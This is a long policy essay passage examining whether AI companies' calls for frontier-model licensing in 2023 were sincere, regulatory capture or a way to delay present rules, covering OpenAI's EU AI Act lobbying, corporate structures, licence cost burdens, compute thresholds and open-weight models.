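Defenders of the AI companies think that telling Congress a product might kill everyone would be a strange way to market it, and car makers do not say this about their cars. The behaviour of other technology executives gives the defenders some support. If talk of extinction were good for business, one would expect to hear it from Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips used to train large models. Huang instead told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

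This view is harder to defend in Microsoft's case. In June 2023, a few weeks after the company called for licensing of both models and data centres, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". If he meant it, fear of superhuman AI does not explain Microsoft's request very well. But Microsoft's chief technology officer signed a public statement that year about the risk of extinction, and a company can also want licences because of lesser dangers, such as criminals misusing a model.

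Critics reply that warning of AI's dangers is also a way to advertise its power, since a machine that could end civilisation could presumably also do commercially valuable work. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard predictions of imminent human-level AI as marketing spin, and noted that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on computing hardware. Altman himself saw no conflict between danger and profit, saying in June 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

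Investors do not seem to mind the warnings. Anthropic told them in its 2026 prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and they bought a record amount of stock. A prospectus has to disclose risks, so the warning is poor evidence of sincerity, but the sale weakens the claim that frightening people must be bad for business. The advertising theory still doesn't easily explain the request for regulation, because a company that only wanted to seem powerful could have described the danger without asking for an agency that could shut it down.

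### What the corporate structures show

In written evidence to the Senate in 2023, Altman made an argument about OpenAI's incentives. He explained that a nonprofit fully controlled the business, and that its directors had a legal duty to pursue safe AGI that benefits people broadly. Most directors were independent and held no shares in OpenAI. "Binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Altman also told Senator Kennedy at the May hearing that he had no equity in the company.

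If the people in charge could not get very rich from a monopoly, they had less reason to seek one, but how much less depends on the profit cap. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's investors may take at most $10 billion in profit, and that a licensing rule shuts out a rival. If the rule raises OpenAI's profits from $4 billion to $8 billion, the investors keep the whole increase. If it raises profits from $20 billion to $40 billion, the whole increase goes to the nonprofit. The cap therefore removes the investors' financial motive only if the company already expects to exceed it. Even then, the nonprofit might want the money for its mission, and the staff might want to win for reasons other than money.

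OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring completed on 28 October 2025, after Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection. Under the terms reported by Fortune (2025), the business became a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a stated public mission as well as its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business but now holds conventional equity, so all stockholders share in any rise in the company's value.

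In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The foundation would also receive more shares if the company reached a certain valuation, so it gains when the business it is supposed to restrain becomes more valuable.

This does not change what Altman stood to earn in May 2023. But he had presented the cap to senators as a binding commitment, and it was gone less than two and a half years later. The argument based on limited profit no longer holds, although the nonprofit still has control, at least formally.

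Anthropic's structure has held up better, although its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 strained it. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders cannot outvote either group, and Anthropic has warned them that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO*.

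This arrangement protects the founders from impatient shareholders, but the founders are large shareholders too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Before the listing, an opinion article in Common Dreams used a lower estimate to argue that such commitments would create a powerful incentive against any pause, even one that Anthropic's own safety researchers recommended. The trustees can replace most of the directors, but the company would still have to meet these commitments.

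That article argued that Congress should block the sale until it had created a federal licence for frontier AI. Three years after Altman's testimony, some supporters of licensing were trying to stop an AI company from raising money.

Amodei's fortune in 2026 is weak evidence of why he asked for mandatory tests in 2023. It is more relevant to his later requests, since he asked Congress for binding rules again eleven days after the listing.

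### Motivated reasoning

A person can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits their firm. For example, a doctor who owns part of a scanning clinic may honestly think her patients need scans, and may also order more than a doctor with no share in the clinic.

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. In "The Case for Motivated Reasoning" (1990), Ziva Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Motivated reasoning is therefore easiest when the evidence is thin and several answers seem reasonable.

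AI policy in 2023 was such a case. A frightened executive could have asked for strict liability, a pause, a government laboratory, rules for the products already on sale or licences for future ones. Each option had serious supporters, and nobody had data that could show which was best. A mild preference for his own company's survival could therefore have decided his choice without his noticing. This explanation is consistent with both the defenders' evidence that the fear was old and real and the critics' point that the remedy was convenient.

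Amodei's account of Anthropic's purpose shows how closely a person's beliefs and interests can coincide. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes the whole industry safer because its rivals copy its practices. Amodei writes that this works better if the careful company is in the lead, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. His evidence includes his own experience that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in it. He may well be right. But his theory implies that the best thing for the world is for Anthropic to do well, and people should ask for better evidence when a conclusion suits the person who holds it so well.

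Hinton was unusually frank about the same tendency in himself. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he had not. In the later podcast, he said that people cannot take a company's money without it influencing them.

Public statements are poor evidence of which of these explanations is true, because an honest believer and a cynic could give the Senate the same testimony. Motivated reasoning is even harder to detect than lying, because the speaker believes what he says and would repeat it in private. It is also not confined to the people who asked for licences, since LeCun concluded that publishing models was safe while being paid by a company that published its own.

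Unlike the view that company leaders are simply sincere, the hypothesis predicts that if a company's interests change while the danger stays the same, its leaders will honestly come to believe that the danger calls for different rules.

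## The view that future licensing was offered in place of present rules

When Altman asked the Senate to introduce AI licensing in May 2023, the European Union was negotiating an AI law that could cover models OpenAI already sold, and OpenAI had been trying to soften that law for almost a year. Some critics therefore suspect that the companies supported strict rules for future models because those rules placed no burden on them and made it easier to resist rules for existing models.

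On this view, the companies wanted less regulation than they would otherwise have faced, which is nearly the reverse of the charge Andreessen and Sacks made. Carpenter and Moss would count seeking less regulation as capture too.

### OpenAI's requests in 2022

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. This scheme suited software built for one purpose, but Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, said that large language models "don't have an inherent use case" (Perrigo, 2023, *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, TIME).

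Legislators tried to close the gap in the spring of 2022. In April, a draft report by two European Parliament committees proposed adding to the high-risk list any system whose text readers could mistake for human writing. In May, France, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed that the Act cover general-purpose AI, according to BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by industry groups.

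Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels that June, the company's first such meeting. Perrigo (2023) obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through freedom of information requests and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials left thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", and that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

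OpenAI responded in September with a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, while admitting that people could put the language model to high-risk uses. Its most important request concerned an exemption in the French draft, which freed providers of general-purpose systems from the high-risk duties if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses. A provider lost the exemption if it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse its system. OpenAI objected that this would leave a provider that studied misuse worse off than one that ignored it.

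That is a good objection, but the replacement OpenAI proposed was more convenient for the company. It would exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took "reasonable mitigation measures". OpenAI said it already did such things, so it could expect to qualify.

The company also wanted to drop the clause on text that passes for human writing, which might have made GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E high-risk regardless of how they were used. It preferred to rely on a separate duty to tell people when content came from an AI. It asked that providers be allowed to make safety updates without repeating the conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the law. It wanted the employment and education categories to cover systems that make decisions about people, but not tools that help someone draft a job advertisement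 or an exam question.

Some of OpenAI's requests were not for less regulation. It supported a fast procedure for adding newly discovered high-risk uses to the list, although it also welcomed a power to remove old ones. The white paper did not propose licences, so in 2022 OpenAI was resisting a present rule without offering future licensing in its place. If it made that exchange at all, it did so in 2023.

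### Altman's warning and Parliament's text

After ChatGPT's success, the members steering the Act through Parliament drafted new duties for general-purpose AI. Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) reported that their March 2023 proposals included international compliance benchmarks and would have treated a company that substantially modified such a system as the provider of a high-risk one. By 26 April, almost three weeks before Altman's Senate testimony, they had deleted the disputed entry from the high-risk list, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), and Parliament's draft no longer classed general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves.

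On 24 May, eight days after that testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act, mainly of its high-risk category. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, adding that there were technical limits to what was possible (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He also told Reuters that the draft was "overregulating" but that he had heard it would "get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied to the threat that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (SiliconANGLE 2023). On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

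OpenAI stayed. OpenAI now publishes summaries of its training data to meet its obligations under the Act.

Breton's word was harsh, since Altman's statement was conditional and any company that cannot obey a law has to leave. But the statement fits awkwardly with what Altman had said in Washington a week earlier, when he agreed with Senator Graham that an agency, which did not yet exist, should be able to put an AI company out of business. In Europe, he was warning that OpenAI might be unable to meet some additional safety requirements that were already in a bill.

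Parliament adopted its text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that this was a position for talks with the Commission and the Council, so TIME was premature in calling it the final text of the law. Parliament created a category of "foundation models", defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks (Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*). These models were not high-risk by default, but a new Article 28b gave their providers separate duties (Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023)).

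The new duties were lighter than OpenAI had feared, but it did not get the exemption it had proposed. TIME called them a "smaller handful" than those for high-risk systems, and listed preventing illegal content, disclosing the use of copyrighted training data and assessing risks. The law firm Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* called the documentation duties "extremely extensive". An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported the separate category.

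The final Act kept special duties for the most powerful models. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. American technology companies continued to lobby over how the rules would work in practice. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the EU was about to weaken the rules.

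### Whether OpenAI caused the changes

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". She was right on three points. Parliament's text left out the default high-risk label and the clause on text that passes for human writing, and added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital-rights group, said this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

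But the documents show only that OpenAI asked for changes and that the text later changed in its favour, not that any official made a change because OpenAI had asked. Other powerful organisations were also pressing for similar things. In the summer of 2022, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems were "purpose neutral" and so not high-risk in themselves. Microsoft signed an industry letter saying that the Act needed no specific section on them. In October the US government warned that risk-management duties for every provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

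By February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) had concluded that a "lobby blitz" by large technology companies had worked, because Parliament and the Council had both put off the question of general-purpose AI. Officials would have heard much the same argument from larger companies and from Washington even if OpenAI had never gone to Brussels. Toner's point about use cases also gave legislators their own reason to create a separate category. The documents are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI changed the law. The case that the industry as a whole changed it is stronger but still circumstantial, and Parliament did reject Microsoft's position that the Act should have no special section.

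Chander thought OpenAI used AI's public benefits in its white paper to "mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation". Leufer read the paper as a request to trust OpenAI to regulate itself. He complained that the company boasted of its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. This complaint is slightly unfair, because OpenAI's replacement wording would have made misuse assessments and mitigation a legal condition of the exemption. But providers would have done the assessments themselves, which supports Leufer's larger point about self-regulation.

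OpenAI told TIME that European policymakers had requested the paper, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The request is relevant because answering legislators' questions is different from pressing unwanted arguments on them, but it does not explain why OpenAI answered as it did.

The dispute was partly over who should have the duties. Google and Microsoft wanted to place them on the business that puts a general model to a high-risk use, which is often a smaller company. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, and more than 50 other institutions and experts objected in April 2023 that only a model's developer knows how it was trained and can change it.

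A game-theory paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), gives some support to this objection. In its model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general system, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the product less safe than having no standard, perhaps because the developer can leave more of the safety work to the specialist. An appropriate standard that binds both does better. The result comes from a simplified model, not European data, but it suggests that who carries the duties could matter as much as how strict they are.

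### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give a scholarly version of the argument, though they write about safety techniques rather than licences. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of two ways to reduce a law's burden. A company can avoid the law, as file-sharing networks tried to avoid copyright through their technical design, or change it, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical work can change the law too.

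Yew and Judge's clearest example is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, which are promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. They also describe the science of testing as young, which becomes a reason to fund research and hold off on binding rules. The research makes the commitments look more credible, and so binding rules look less necessary. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters do a controlled burn of a strip of land to deprive a wildfire of fuel.

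People who hold this view quote Amodei's 2024 warning about a California bill, "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its safety policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". A company that fears only future models could honestly write that sentence, but a company that wanted a reputation for caution without any interruption to sales would write it too.

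Yew and Judge also give the example of OpenAI telling a US agency in 2023 that the science of risk evaluation was "nascent". The statement seems to come from OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted two days before Parliament's vote. According to Search Engine Journal, the comment also suggested that future models with significant risks might need registration and licensing. OpenAI therefore wanted research and voluntary practice for the present and licences later. This fits somewhat better with the suspicion that it offered future licensing in place of present rules than with Yew and Judge's account.

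Yew and Judge describe how the techniques affect regulation. They do not claim that the techniques fail to make AI safer, or that companies adopt them in bad faith, and a test can be useful both for finding dangers and for delaying a law. Their argument also applies to companies that never asked for licences. Google urged the EU to leave open-source software out of the Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final Act largely exempts it except in high-risk and certain other uses. If Google could resist European rules without promising to accept licences, it is not obvious why OpenAI would have needed to make that promise.

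### Strict rules for some models and light rules for others

Defenders of the companies can say that it is consistent to want licences for future models but not for present ones, just as most people want a licence for a nuclear reactor but not for a toaster. The white paper was about GPT-3, which was not a plausible threat to civilisation. In written answers to senators after the hearing, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", and he had told Senator Hirono much the same in person.

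The substitution theory also has a practical difficulty, because an American licence could not replace a European law. No document from Brussels shows anyone offering one in exchange for the other. At most, critics can say that Altman's reputation for wanting regulation may have made his objections sound more reasonable when he toured European capitals.

But the reactor comparison covers only extreme dangers. The EU's high-risk list mostly covered harms that a fairly weak system can do, such as unfairly rejecting a job applicant. OpenAI agreed that a system making hiring decisions should count as high-risk, but it wanted the duties to apply to the use of a system for such decisions. That is a defensible position, although it also meant that OpenAI's customers would carry most of the burden.

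Manipulation is the hardest case for the defence. At the Senate hearing, Altman had suggested that the ability to persuade could trigger licensing. The clause OpenAI had opposed in Europe covered a closely related ability, writing text that people mistake for a person's. In London, Altman still worried about AI-generated disinformation in the 2024 election, but said that social media platforms mattered more, because false text that nobody spreads is "not going to do much". Labels may well be a better remedy than high-risk status, but it is odd to think that persuasion might justify a federal licence in the United States and need only a label in Europe, unless the licence was meant for a much more persuasive system.

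His written answers described the models he wanted to license as likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". Defenders will read this as a threshold set where danger begins, and critics as one set at the limit of what OpenAI's products could do. In 2023 both readings put the threshold in the same place, so the wording can't be used to choose between them. As its products improve, OpenAI should accept licensing of its own models if it meant what it said, but keep finding reasons to move the threshold if it was buying time.

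### What each explanation predicts

OpenAI's opposition to strict European duties on every general-purpose model counts against the view that it mainly wanted to keep out competitors. A start-up or a group of volunteers would have found those duties harder to meet than a company backed by Microsoft, so a company looking for a barrier might have welcomed them. OpenAI argued against them both before and after ChatGPT made it the market leader. This is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI sincerely wanted licensing or offered it in place of present rules, because a sincere company could also have thought it a mistake to label these models high-risk.

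The table shows what a company would probably do if each motive were its main one. Bills that would have bound the companies within a year or two are a better test of motive than hearings, because supporting them meant accepting specific duties by a set date.

| | To keep out competitors | To reduce a danger they feared | To put off present rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Low enough to catch challengers, or likely to catch them soon | Wherever the danger begins, even if the company's own next model crosses it | Above everything the company sells, and vague or rising as its products improve |
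| **Open models** | Conditions that a developer who publishes its model cannot meet | Limits only on models capable of serious harm, whoever makes them | Little interest, since the company does not expect the rule to take effect soon |
| **Real bills** | Support for those that burden rivals more, even if they are expensive | Support for those that address the danger, even if they are imperfect | Praise for the aim, objections to the text, and calls for a later or different law |
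| **Costs** | Acceptance of costs that rivals would find harder to bear | Acceptance of some costs that rivals do not share, such as delaying a profitable model | Promises of future costs and resistance to present ones |

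## Whether licensing would have favoured large companies whatever its backers intended

A licence can protect established companies even if everyone who asked for it was sincere. Several critics therefore focus on how licensing would have affected the market and say little about why OpenAI or Microsoft wanted it.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, was one of the earliest to argue that licensing would favour large companies. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) answered a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and suggested licensing as one way to enforce them. If AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten society, Howard argued, licensing would be unnecessary and might hand a few companies a valuable market, which he thought people could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, a licensing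 board would decide who may build it, and the companies with permission would have an advantage that nobody else could match.

Howard's reasoning about the second future depends on the difference between a model and a service. People who use ChatGPT have restricted access to the model behind it, while OpenAI's staff can study the model directly, retrain it and use it to build the next one. If each model helps to build its successor, the gap between the two groups keeps growing. Howard therefore thought that licensing becomes more harmful as AI becomes more powerful, whereas supporters of licensing think that greater danger makes a loss of competition more acceptable. The two sides disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Howard believed that most people would use powerful models to create and protect. That may be true, but it would not be enough if one attacker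 could do harm that millions of defenders could not undo.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, worried about more ordinary results of having few developers. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they pointed out that if thousands of apps use one model, a single security flaw affects them all. A job applicant whom the model marks down could be rejected by every employer that uses it. They also called the lobbying for licences regulatory capture, but the rest of their argument does not depend on the lobbyists' motives.

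The fullest academic treatment is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, who are lawyers and computer scientists based mainly at Stanford. They say a rule can fail by not reducing the harm it targets, or by reducing that harm while damaging something else the public values. They think AI licensing risks both failures, and that competition is among the things it could damage. They mention Altman's support for licensing but do not examine his reasons for it.

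The R Street Institute, a think tank, also allows for sincere supporters, casting AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" of Bruce Yandle's model.

Carpenter and Moss's definition requires intent, so an argument about effects cannot establish capture. But a legislator voting on a licensing bill has more reason to care about the bill's effects than about Altman's intent.

### How a fixed cost falls on different budgets

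The usual argument that licensing favours large companies starts from costs that do not depend on a company's size. A developer that needs a licence must hire lawyers, run the required tests, pay auditors and keep records. These costs take up a smaller share of a larger company's annual budget.

Suppose a licence costs every company $10 million. A company with a budget of $1 billion would spend 1% of it on the licence, while a company with a budget of $20 million would spend 50%. The smaller company would probably give up or sell itself to the larger one.

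OpenAI's answer was a threshold below which nobody needs a licence. Suppose the line is a budget of $100 million.

| Developer's budget | Share spent on a $10 million licence, no exemption | Share with an exemption below $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $99 million | about 10% | 0% |
| $101 million | about 10% | about 10% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |

The exemption spares the smallest company entirely, so the heaviest burden falls on the company just above the threshold. That company still pays ten times the share that the largest one does, and it is also the most likely to become a serious competitor soon.

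The exemption also gives companies a reason to stay small. A developer with $105 million that crosses the $100 million threshold has $95 million left to spend on its model after paying for the licence. If it stays just below the threshold, it can spend almost $100 million on the model. Only a developer with more than $110 million can build a more expensive model by crossing the threshold than by staying below it. In general, a developer with budget R can spend more on its model by crossing a threshold T only if R is greater than T + F, where F is the cost of the licence.

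A higher threshold shrinks this problem, because the company just above the line pays a share of about F/T. If the line were at $500 million, a $10 million licence would cost that company 2%. Some of the cost also varies between companies, because a company with more models has more to test and a regulator may examine the largest companies more closely. Costs that rise in proportion to a company's budget take the same share from every company, so they give the largest no advantage.

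Whether F/R is large enough to matter depends on F, and good estimates of it for frontier models are hard to find. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a quality-management system for the AI Act's high-risk systems would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Even the higher setup cost is less than 2% of a €20 million budget.

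Drug approval is at the other extreme. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 medicines in which the median cost of bringing a new one to market was $1.141 billion. They also cite a study of novel medical devices in which the only meaningful competition came from established manufacturers. But the figure for medicines includes the research needed to develop them, much of which a company would have to do even without a regulator. An AI licence would hardly affect competition if it cost as much as a quality-management system, but could end it if it required anything like clinical trials. The proposals of 2023 did not settle how demanding a licence would be.

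Existing companies can also influence the design of a licence so that its requirements cost more, according to a 2023 article in the magazine Reason. A company with $1 billion might be glad to pay $20 million for a licence if the same price kept out a rival with $100 million.

### Delay and refusal

A start-up that can't afford a licence might borrow the money or find a richer investor. Waiting for permission is harder to deal with, because the company has to pay its staff while it has nothing to sell.

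Reviews of medicines show how much the wait can vary. The median review by the Food and Drug Administration took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, although researchers suspected that the agency saved some of that time by relying on less evidence.

Suppose a start-up has $20 million and spends $1 million a month on staff and offices. It would spend 5% of its money during a 30-day review and half during a ten-month review. If the review took 2.8 years, the company would run out of money after 20 months, with more than a year still to wait. A large developer would wait just as long to release a new model, but it could keep selling its old one.

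Delay would hurt established companies in another way, because they change their models often. Ball (2025) says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update models almost weekly, and a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. Guha and colleagues describe one way to limit the problem, which the Food and Drug Administration has begun to use for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer describes certain future changes in advance, and the first approval covers them. If an AI regulator refused to do this, the companies with the most products would have the most applications in the queue.

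A company also risks being refused a licence after it has paid to train a model. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and would bring in $150 million if approved. An investor who puts the chance of refusal at one in ten expects average revenue of $135 million and a profit of $35 million. At four in ten, the investor expects average revenue of $90 million and a loss of $10 million, and so would not fund the model. In this example, training stops being worthwhile once the chance of refusal exceeds one in three. An established company would probably face a lower chance of refusal, since it has been through the process before and knows what the regulator expects.

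Unclear standards would widen this difference. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin mostly with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and adopt more specific rules as they learn. Their reasons are good, mainly that the risks are poorly understood and detailed rules would soon be out of date. But one of their stated assumptions is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and they say more specific rules might be better if this is wrong. The assumption is reasonable for OpenAI or Google, but less so for a company that has only just crossed the threshold.

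However, specific rules might be hard to write. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that simply copying the approval process for medicines would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the dangers. Guha and colleagues add that car makers can reproduce common accidents in crash tests, while a general-purpose model may have uses that nobody has thought of when the regulator tests it.

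A licence can also help newcomers. Patients cannot easily judge an unknown surgeon, but a medical licence lets them trust one without a reputation. A hospital might likewise buy a model from a start-up it would not have trusted without a licence. The evidence from occupational licensing, which Guha and colleagues review, is mixed. Some studies found that the quality of care improved after states began to license health workers. Others found smaller gains in quality as the requirements became stricter, and a 2015 White House report concluded that licensing reduced employment in the licensed occupations. A moderate licence may therefore do more good per dollar than a demanding one, but studies of workers such as nurses and midwives are weak evidence about companies with data centres.

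### The thresholds that governments chose

No Western government licensed frontier models in 2023, but the thresholds in several later laws and orders give a better idea of who might have needed a licence.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023; rescinded January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | Report training plans and safety test results to the government |
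| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish information about new models; larger developers must also publish a safety framework |

Schuett and colleagues described the threshold in President Biden's executive order as above every system that existed when he signed it. This was close to what Altman had asked for. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times lower, and the European Commission can change it or add models that fall below it.

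All three thresholds would have exempted the cheap models of 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models that summer, could be trained for less than $1 million. Its developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That would cost about $800,000 at the lowest hourly price Kapoor and Narayanan found ($1.44) and almost $2.3 million at the highest ($4.10). An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion of the relevant operations per second, so the training took no more than about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is 6% of the European threshold and less than 1% of the American one.

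California's revenue test addresses the problem of fixed costs. Even if the fuller duties cost $10 million a year, probably an overestimate for a law that mostly requires publication, they would take at most 2% of a covered company's revenue. A threshold based on computing power sets no such limit, because a young company can spend its investors' money on a huge model before it has sold anything.

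A revenue test would protect newcomers, but it could also exempt dangerous models, because sales do not measure danger. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would have required a licence only from dominant platforms, defined by their numbers of users and their sales. It would have applied to established companies and spared their challengers, the reverse of what critics feared from Altman's plan. But Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a company may not need a large market share to build something that changes the world.

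### What happens to a fixed line over time

Ball, like the critics of OpenAI's exemption, objects that a fixed threshold covers more developers every year, and he adds that the smaller ones may be unable to comply.

The first of two separate changes is that computing gets cheaper. Suppose that the smallest training run requiring a licence uses 10²⁶ operations and costs $100 million when the law begins, and that a licence costs $10 million, adding 10% to the cost of the run. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs $25 million four years later, and a $10 million licence adds 40%. The law then covers poorer companies and adds proportionally more to their costs, even though the regulator has changed nothing.

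The second change is that developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the computing needed to train an image classifier to a given level, or a halving about every 15 months. If the computing needed for language models fell at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴ seven years later, well below even the European threshold. Guha and colleagues therefore worry that compute thresholds will miss models that regulators care about.

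So a fixed compute threshold can cover too many developers and too few dangerous models at once. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up with more efficient models, but that would cover still more small companies. Raising it each year to follow the frontier would leave out last year's models. If one of those models could help someone make a biological weapon last year, it can still do so this year, and more people can afford to build it.

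Ball gives the best reason for following the frontier anyway. New abilities appear there first, when society is least prepared for them, and watching a few leading companies shows what many others will soon have. On this view, licensing gives society time to strengthen other defences, such as controls on laboratory supplies. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it could provide "a few years" at most. They meant this as a criticism, but a few years might be valuable if governments used them well.

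A threshold based on capability, which Altman and Microsoft preferred, avoids the second change because it covers a dangerous model however little computing it took to train. It also soon applies to challengers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about four months. If that gap holds and the threshold is set just above the capability of every model on sale today, the best open models would cross it about four months after the market leaders.

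This limits what OpenAI's exemption shows about the effects of its plan. Hobbyists and businesses that build on other people's models might have stayed exempt for many years, but well-funded challengers would soon have needed the same licence as OpenAI. They could usually have paid for one, so its conditions would have mattered more to them than its price.

### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

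Meta cannot recall or monitor a model once it has published the weights. OpenAI runs its models on computers it controls, so it can block a customer, add a safeguard or withdraw a model.

Ball says that developers of open models also cannot guarantee that safeguards will survive, because users can remove them with little computing power. Howard similarly wrote that even if an open model had the same training and data as a closed model with regulatory approval, its developer could never offer the same safety guarantees, since anyone could retrain it for another purpose.

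If a licence required continuous monitoring or lasting safeguards, a developer of open models could not comply, whatever its budget. The regulator would have to either waive the requirement for open models, which would weaken the rule, or refuse to license them, which would amount to a ban on open models above the threshold.

A regulator could try to avoid this choice by judging an open model once, before release, on what it could do after someone removed every safeguard. An open model that was harmless even then would pass, but a capable one might fail even though a company could sell a closed model with the same abilities and monitor its use. The different treatment would have a real basis in safety, but it would also remove the free competitor to the companies that keep their models closed.

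Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a new model. People adapt open models constantly and cheaply, as Luke Sernau described in his memo. Requiring a new application for each substantial change could lead to thousands of applications for a single open model. Without that requirement, a developer could get a licence for a harmless version and leave others to make it dangerous.

Losing open models would harm research and oversight as well as competition. Guha and colleagues note that much of what researchers know about large models comes from work on open ones, so a rule that discouraged their release could leave regulators knowing less. Outside experts also find flaws that a company's own staff miss. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the extra risk they created, but said this could change with more capable models.

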